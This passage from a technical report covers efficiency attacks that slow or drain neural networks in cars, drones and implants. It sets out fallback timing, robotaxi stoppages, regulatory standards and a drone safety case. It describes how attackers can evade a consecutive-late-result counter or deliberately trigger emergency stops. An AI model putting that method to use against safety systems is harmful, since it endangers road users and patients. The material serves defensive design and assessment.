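The road known to be clear is the stretch that the network's last good result confirmed, minus the distance the vehicle has travelled since. The monitor has to switch to braking while the vehicle can still stop within what remains.

The simple controller should run on its own processor, so that it doesn't slow down when the network's chip is throttled or its memory is crowded. The small Crazyflie drone runs flight control on one chip and its network on another. The simple controller also needs its own power supply, because a voltage drop on a shared supply could restart both processors. A second copy of the same network would add little protection, since an image that slows one copy would probably slow the other.

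### From the first late frame to a standstill

The car from the earlier examples travels at 30 m/s and recognises obstacles at 80 metres. Its tracker needs three frames to confirm an object, during which the car covers 2 metres, so a good result can vouch for 78 metres of road. Suppose each result is due 33 milliseconds after its frame, and five late results in a row trigger the simple controller. Allowing the usual 200 milliseconds before the brakes engage gives this timeline:

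| Time since last good frame | Event | Late results in a row | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Camera takes the last frame that the network finishes on time | 0 | 0 m |
| 67 ms | First late result; the tracker starts predicting | 1 | 2 m |
| 100 ms | Prediction continues | 2 | 3 m |
| 133 ms | Prediction continues | 3 | 4 m |
| 167 ms | Prediction continues | 4 | 5 m |
| 200 ms | The simple controller takes over | 5 | 6 m |
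| 400 ms | The brakes engage | – | 12 m |
| 4.7 s | The car stands still | – | 76 m |

The car stops with almost 2 metres to spare. With a watchdog set to one second, it would cover 36 metres before braking and could hit a stationary obstacle at about 18 m/s. The calculation assumes that nothing enters the road during the gap, so the simple controller also needs a sensor independent of the network, such as a radar that triggers harder braking.

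An attacker can exploit a counter that tracks only consecutive late results. If four results in every five are late, the counter never reaches five. If an obstacle comes into view just after a good frame, the next good frame comes 167 milliseconds later, and the two that confirm the obstacle take another 333. The network adds 25 milliseconds, and planning and brake pressure add 200, which brings the delay to 725 milliseconds. Only 520 are available, so the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. A second counter should therefore limit the number of late results within, say, the last second.

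A car stopped in a motorway lane is hardly safe. SAE, which defines the levels of automated driving, uses the term minimal risk condition for the stable, stopped state that an automated car should reach when it can't continue. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues for a minimum standard for that state. In his view, a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over, rather than Level 4.

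Reaching the hard shoulder takes longer than stopping, and the car must still detect what is ahead on the way there. Slowing down first helps. With 78 metres of clear road, a car travelling at 30 m/s has 0.46 seconds before the brakes must engage. At 15 m/s, the braking distance falls to 16 metres and the car has 4.1 seconds. At that speed, even a badly delayed detector may be fast enough to guide the car to the side, unless the delays keep growing.

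### Bringing a drone home

A drone can't stop and wait for long, because hovering uses about as much power as flying. It has to keep enough energy to return or land:

reserve = power × (distance home / safe speed + landing time)

A slow network lowers the safe speed, so it also increases the reserve. Take a drone that draws 360 watts, can fly for 15 minutes, is one kilometre from home and needs 30 seconds to land. At the safe speeds calculated earlier, it needs these shares of its full battery:

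| Reaction time | Sensing 10 m ahead | Sensing 2 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 15% | 31% |
| 1 s | 21% | 69% |

If the energy reserve is sized for a fast network, the drone may not be able to get home with a slow one. Many drones avoid this by climbing to a preset height above trees and buildings and returning by satellite positioning, which does not need the obstacle network. If the height is wrong or the positioning fails, the drone may have to land where it is. A downward distance sensor can control the descent, but it can't distinguish open ground from a crowd.

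### An implant's basic mode

An implant should keep its essential function when the network is off. A pacemaker could pace at a fixed rate, as the affected Abbott models did during their firmware update, and a monitor could switch to a simple heart-rate threshold, though with more false alarms.

The designer has to reserve energy for this mode. The illustrative implant used 31.7 microwatts without its network, so it would need 500 joules, or 5% of its battery, for six months of basic operation, which is enough time to arrange surgery. If the network stayed on at its usual 10 microwatts, the same reserve would last about four and a half months. If repeated false alarms kept the network running constantly, the reserve would last under six days. The implant should disconnect the network before the battery drains to the reserve, using a switch that the network's software can't override.

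Basic mode can also harm the patient. A fixed pacing rate does not rise with exercise, and a defibrillator that classifies rhythms by heart rate alone may deliver unnecessary shocks. If the device cannot leave basic mode on its own, one successful attack removes the network's benefit until a doctor turns the network back on.

### Triggering the fallback on purpose

A fallback can make an attack easier, because the attacker no longer has to delay the network's results until the car crashes. In the timeline, five late results are enough to make the car stop. A driver who follows one second behind and needs 1.5 seconds to react can't avoid hitting it, even with equally good brakes.

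In the *TrackFlood* stress test, Gu and colleagues made the tracker OC-SORT miss every 33-millisecond deadline, so the rule would start a stop after five late results, within a fifth of a second. With ByteTrack, 62% of results were late. If each result was late independently of the others, five late results in a row would occur after 26 frames on average, in less than a second.

The rule could also stop cars whose processing nobody has seriously slowed down. BoT-SORT with motion compensation missed 12% of deadlines under the barely visible pattern, mostly because of its own image processing. On the same assumption, the rule would trigger an emergency stop about every 25 minutes. Late results tend to cluster, so the real interval could be shorter.

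Raising the threshold would prevent some false stops but use up the car's slack. A graded response is usually better. The car slows down after the first few late results and stops only if they continue. An attacker can still make the car slow down, but dropping from 30 to 25 m/s is much less dangerous than braking hard. The device should also record each trigger. It should return to normal only after a sustained run of good results, or an attacker could make it switch back and forth.

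### When every car asks for help at once

Driverless taxis can also wait and request help from a person. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests delayed some replies. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and said it was now adapting them to its current scale.

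Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's utilities regulator. A car that asks for confirmation waits until someone answers. The number of requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as congestion.

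As in the GateDrain simulation, a modest excess of requests can produce long waits. In an invented example, if remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, 275 cars are waiting after 55 minutes, and the newest will wait almost 14 minutes. Waymo has not published the real figures. At a hearing in March 2026, it declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

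On this account, the remote support was overloaded, not the cars' neural networks. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. But the queue may not explain every stop. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and Smith speculated that poor handling of the queue could have made the delays worse.

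The stopped cars got in the way of emergency services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describe an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked it, and two fires where cars obstructed firefighters. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, so the system for getting stuck cars moved was overloaded too. The agency cautions that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

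Waymo says it has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The second change is more useful because it reduces the workload when demand is highest.

In a later incident, on 4 July 2026, road closures and crowds after a fireworks display trapped around a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco, some for so long that their batteries went flat, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). At the 800–1,000 watts estimated earlier, a robotaxi's computing uses at most 1 kilowatt-hour during an hour's wait, a small part of an electric car's battery capacity. The cars that went flat had probably started with little charge or used much more power for air conditioning. A car that may have to wait needs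 an energy reserve, just as a drone does.

The largest stoppage of 2026 is weaker evidence of overload. On 31 March, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos of stopped cars being hit from behind. Four weeks later, The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported that Baidu had not commented on the cause.

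Less reliable accounts of the cause conflict. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Phoenix, states without a source that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered a minimal-risk stop on the spot. *200 robotaxi tê liệt giữa đường, Trung Quốc dừng cấp phép*, from the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức, cites an unnamed source who said engineers had ordered the cars to stop so that they could collect data. In both accounts the cars stopped as instructed and left passengers stranded in traffic, and neither describes an overload. The Phoenix article also reports that a draft Chinese standard would require an automated car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

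## Evidence for regulators and safety assessors

Once the limits and the fallback are in place, the manufacturer has to convince a regulator or safety assessor that they work. Most of the rules for vehicles, medical devices and aircraft do not mention efficiency attacks, and several are older than the first paper on them. The rules do contain explicit duties on timing, availability and testing, and an assessor can infer from these that the manufacturer should consider such attacks. The inference is usually reasonable, but a manufacturer can dispute it more easily than an explicit duty.

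### Road vehicles

Five documents cover most of the ground for cars:

| Document | Explicit duty | What an assessor must infer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018), on faults in electronics and software | Estimate upper limits for execution time and memory; stop less critical software from disturbing critical software | The estimate should hold for inputs that an attacker chooses |
| ISO 21448 (2022), on hazards without a fault | Find the conditions in which a working system performs too poorly to be safe | A late result in a crowded street counts as poor performance |
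| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on AI | Give a structured argument, with evidence, that the AI part is safe enough | The argument should cover time and energy |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), on cybersecurity | Identify what an attacker could damage, including availability, and rate the harm and the feasibility | The network's response time is one of the things to protect |
| UN Regulation 155 (2021), on approval of vehicle types | Assess a list of threats and any other relevant risk, and test the protection | An efficiency attack is a relevant risk |

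Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it, which include the EU member states and Japan but not the United States. The ISO documents are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them.

ISO 26262 has the most detailed rules on timing. Its examples of interference between programs include blocked execution and wrongly allocated processor time. It also uses a fault-tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time in which a fault could lead to a hazardous event if nothing intervenes. The fallback has to act within this interval. But a network that slows down on an unusual image may be working as designed, so the slowdown may not count as a fault under the standard.

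ISO 21448 covers the delay that occurs when a real crowd gives the tracker too many bounding boxes to process on time, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. If an attacker causes the same delay with a projector, it falls under ISO/SAE 21434. One test with the maximum number of boxes can serve as evidence for both standards.

Regulation 155 explicitly covers denial of service and requires manufacturers to have measures to detect such an attack and recover from it. Its examples are sending garbage data to the vehicle, flooding its internal network and sending messages to a control unit at a high rate. These all rely on sending a large volume of data, which an efficiency attack does not need.

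ISO/SAE 21434 lets engineers rate how feasible an attack is by the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment it needs. SlowPerception would rate as more feasible because it uses a cheap projector. However, the attacker must also know the car's detector, which would lower the rating unless the manufacturer uses a publicly available detector.

### Medical devices

Since March 2023, US law has required manufacturers of "cyber devices" to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities, show that they have processes for keeping the devices secure, and list the devices' software components. Cyber devices contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) gives non-binding guidance on these requirements.

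FDA's guidance makes availability a security objective and defines it as being usable "on a timely basis in the expected manner". An assessor can therefore treat a late answer as a loss of availability. FDA also recommends that devices withstand denial of service, network outages and excessive traffic from other products. The examples in that recommendation don't include inputs that increase a model's computation or drain a battery.

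A passage on software anomalies applies better to efficiency attacks. FDA notes that a sporadic anomaly may be acceptable in normal use, but that an attacker could find a way to cause it continuously. For example, an occasional false alarm is harmless in the implant that wakes its network for suspicious heartbeats, but constant false alarms drain the battery. FDA also wants manufacturers to describe how they would handle an attack that harms many patients at once. A poisoned model in a software update could cause such harm.

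The electrical safety standard IEC 60601-1 requires the manufacturer to identify the device's essential performance and set limits for it. Essential performance means the clinical functions whose loss or degradation would create an unacceptable risk. If a monitor must sound an alarm within ten seconds, a network that delays the alarm beyond that exceeds the limit, whatever the cause of the delay.

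For implants with their own battery, ISO 14708-1 requires advance notice before the battery runs out and limits surface heating to 2°C. A notice based on normal consumption may come too late if constant false alarms keep the network running. The heat limit applies in normal operation and with any single fault. An input that keeps the network running is not a component fault, so a manufacturer could pass both tests without trying such an input.

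### Aircraft and drones

Software for certified aircraft usually follows DO-178C, an industry standard that includes checks on worst-case execution time. Under guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), developers using processors with several cores should also identify how programs on different cores can slow each other down.

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. It sets objectives for verifying the trained model again on the hardware that will run it in flight, and for identifying security risks that machine learning introduces. The security objective is general, so the assessor has to infer that it includes efficiency attacks. The paper is not law, though EASA began consulting on more formal specifications in November 2025.

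Small drones on low-risk flights do not need such certification. For riskier flights, the operator generally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment, in which an assessor could ask about late results and energy reserves.

### Rules that apply across products

The clearest mention of efficiency attacks is in a taxonomy rather than a rule. That taxonomy, from the US standards institute NIST (2025), gives energy-latency attacks their own identifier, NISTAML.014, and classes them as attacks on availability. According to Kiribuchi and colleagues, MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI that security teams use, has a matching entry called "Cost Harvesting". An assessor can cite these two entries to reject the argument that such attacks are too obscure for a threat list.

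The taxonomy is less useful for testing. Its chapters on attacks and mitigations for predictive models cover evasion, poisoning and privacy, but none is devoted to energy-latency attacks. Most of the strong attacks on object detectors needed the model's weights, whereas NIST describes energy-latency attacks as needing only the ability to submit inputs. That description is true of some attacks, but a threat model should not copy it unchanged.

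*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance". The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and a network that detects a pedestrian too late does not achieve it. This is a good argument that the article covers efficiency attacks.

The article's list of AI-specific attacks is less helpful. It includes poisoned data and models, inputs designed to cause a mistake, and attacks on confidentiality. Sponge poisoning fits the entries on poisoning, but a correct answer that arrives late may not count as a mistake. The article also requires manufacturers to declare accuracy but not latency. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies wider legal shortcomings in the same provisions.

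How Article 15 applies depends on the product. Medical devices are in Section A of the Act's Annex I, so the article applies to them directly if the network is high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets the Commission limit particular requirements where product law already gives equal protection. Vehicles and aircraft, including drones, are in Section B, so Article 15 does not bind their manufacturers directly, but the EU has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle and aviation rules on AI.

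The amendment also postponed the duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, they now apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which include medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III. A manufacturer designing an implant now would probably still be selling it in 2028.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act explicitly requires products with digital elements to protect their essential functions against denial of service. Most of the Act's duties apply from December 2027. It excludes medical devices, type-approved vehicles and certified aviation products because they have their own rules. Of the devices discussed here, it mainly affects drones that need no aviation certificate and wearables that are not medical devices.

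### A safety case for a drone

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. The example below is for a small delivery drone and covers only stationary obstacles. All test results are invented.

The drone flies at up to 9 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and senses obstacles 10 metres ahead. Braking takes 8.1 metres, which leaves 1.9 metres, or 211 milliseconds, for the delay. The drone needs 50 milliseconds to tilt and start braking. Its camera takes a frame every 80 milliseconds, and an obstacle may appear just after one, so the result has to arrive within

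211 − 50 − 80 = 81 ms

of the next frame. The manufacturer sets the deadline at 80 milliseconds and makes the drone brake as soon as one result is late.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Budget: the drone can stop if each result arrives within 80 ms or braking starts at once | The calculation above, and braking tests with the heaviest load |
| Measured worst case: ordinary use meets the deadline | 200,000 frames at the highest rated temperature, with all software running and an old battery; longest 58 ms, no throttling |
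| Input-dependent stages: only NMS and the tracker take longer on some images | Review of the code, and timing of each stage on empty and crowded scenes |
| Caps: no number of boxes can cause a late result | Artificial boxes that fill every cap in the same frame, on a hot chip; longest 71 ms |
| Attack tests: a skilled attacker does no better | Three weeks of attacks by outside testers who had the weights and knew the caps; longest 69 ms |
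| Fallback: the drone brakes if a result is late anyway | 1,000 forced late results; braking began within 50 ms each time |
| Energy: the drone can still get home | The computer's highest power, 15 watts instead of 10, shortens a 15-minute flight by 12 seconds; the drone keeps 22% of its battery for a slow return from 1 km |

None of the 200,000 frames was late, but the true rate could still be about 0.7 late frames an hour. The test with full caps is more useful than the attack test because it does not depend on the testers' skill. It is still a measurement rather than a proven bound, so the safety case relies on the fallback to handle whatever the tests missed.

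Even after the fallback has succeeded 1,000 times, up to 0.3% of late results could still fail to trigger braking. In ordinary use, that would mean at most about one failure in 500 flight hours. An attacker who found a way past the caps could make late results common, and this limit would no longer hold.

An assessor should also look for hazards that the claims do not cover. If an attack makes the detector miss a wall but still produce results on time, nothing in this table stops the drone. Addressing this hazard requires a separate argument about accuracy, or a second sensor. Because the drone brakes at the first late result, an attacker can also halt it easily by delaying one. A manufacturer that wanted to tolerate one late result would have to lower the speed limit to about 8.6 m/s.

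### What a report on an attack test must state

Gu and colleagues list the measures researchers use for these attacks: slowdown factors, milliseconds, arithmetic operations, joules, tokens, frames per second and crash rates. Most of these cannot be converted into one another. A slowdown factor for one stage is also of little use for assessing the whole pipeline unless the report gives the times used to calculate it.

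An assessor can use a slowdown factor if the report states:

- the quantity measured, the stages included, and the values before and after in milliseconds or joules
- the chip, power mode, clock setting and temperature, and what other software was running
- the versions of the model and software, the number format, the image size, the confidence threshold and every cap
- the ordinary inputs used for comparison, including how crowded they were
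- the number of frames, the median, the 99.9th percentile, the maximum and the longest run of late results
- the deadline or energy budget, and how often the device exceeded it
- what the attacker knew and could alter, how visible the change was, and whether the test used real objects or edited recordings
- how long each altered input took to prepare, how many attempts failed, and whether the attacker adapted to the defences
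- what happened to the device's answers, and whether the fallback worked

For penetration tests, FDA also recommends stating who did the testing, how independent they were of the developers, and how long they spent. These details matter most when an attack fails. If testers spent only an afternoon trying a published attack pattern, its failure is weak evidence that the model resists attack, since such patterns often fail on models they were not made for.

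### When old evidence no longer applies

The measurements belong to one combination of model, software and hardware. A change to any of them can invalidate part of the safety case:

| Change | What it can alter | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights, same layers | Confidence scores, number of boxes, zeros, share of early exits | Energy, counts in crowded scenes, attack tests |
| New image size, threshold or cap | Number of boxes each stage handles | Test with full caps, attack tests |
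| New number format, such as 8-bit weights | Speed, zeros and, slightly, the answers | Timing, energy, attack tests |
| New driver, compiler or other software | Speed of each stage, rare delays | Long timing run, test with full caps |
| New chip, case or cooling | All times, energies and temperatures | All measurements |

The change in the first row is easy to overlook because a retrained network has the same layers and the same maximum arithmetic. In the early-exit network, 80% of images stopped after 30% of the arithmetic. If only 60% stop there after retraining, the average arithmetic per image rises by 32%, from 0.44 to 0.58 of the maximum. If the illustrative implant used such a network and its energy use rose in proportion, then even without an attack its battery would last 7.1 years instead of 7.6.

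FDA's guidance could lead a manufacturer to skip these tests. It recommends a shorter submission for changes that are generally unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and it lists as one of these a change to an algorithm that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity the same. A retrained network seems to fit that description. Before relying on the shorter submission, the manufacturer should show by measurement that the network's running time and energy use have not changed. FDA also lets manufacturers of AI devices get certain future changes approved in advance, and the plan for those changes could include the time and energy limits as conditions.

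A faster chip also needs new tests, because its speed in normal operation poorly predicts its speed under attack. The Overload measurements on different processors showed this.

A new chip can also create a weakness that the old one lacked. Suppose the new chip skips zeros, which the old one did not, and this cuts the network's normal energy use by 30%. If the manufacturer then fits a smaller battery, an input without zeros can exceed the new energy budget, although no such input could have exceeded the old one.

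Devices in use may run different versions, because not every owner installs updates. The FDA recommends assessing vulnerabilities for each version still in use and repeating security tests at regular intervals, for example once a year. The test with full caps takes minutes once the chip is hot, so a manufacturer can run it on every new version. Attack tests take much longer, and testers have to design new attacks after the network is retrained.
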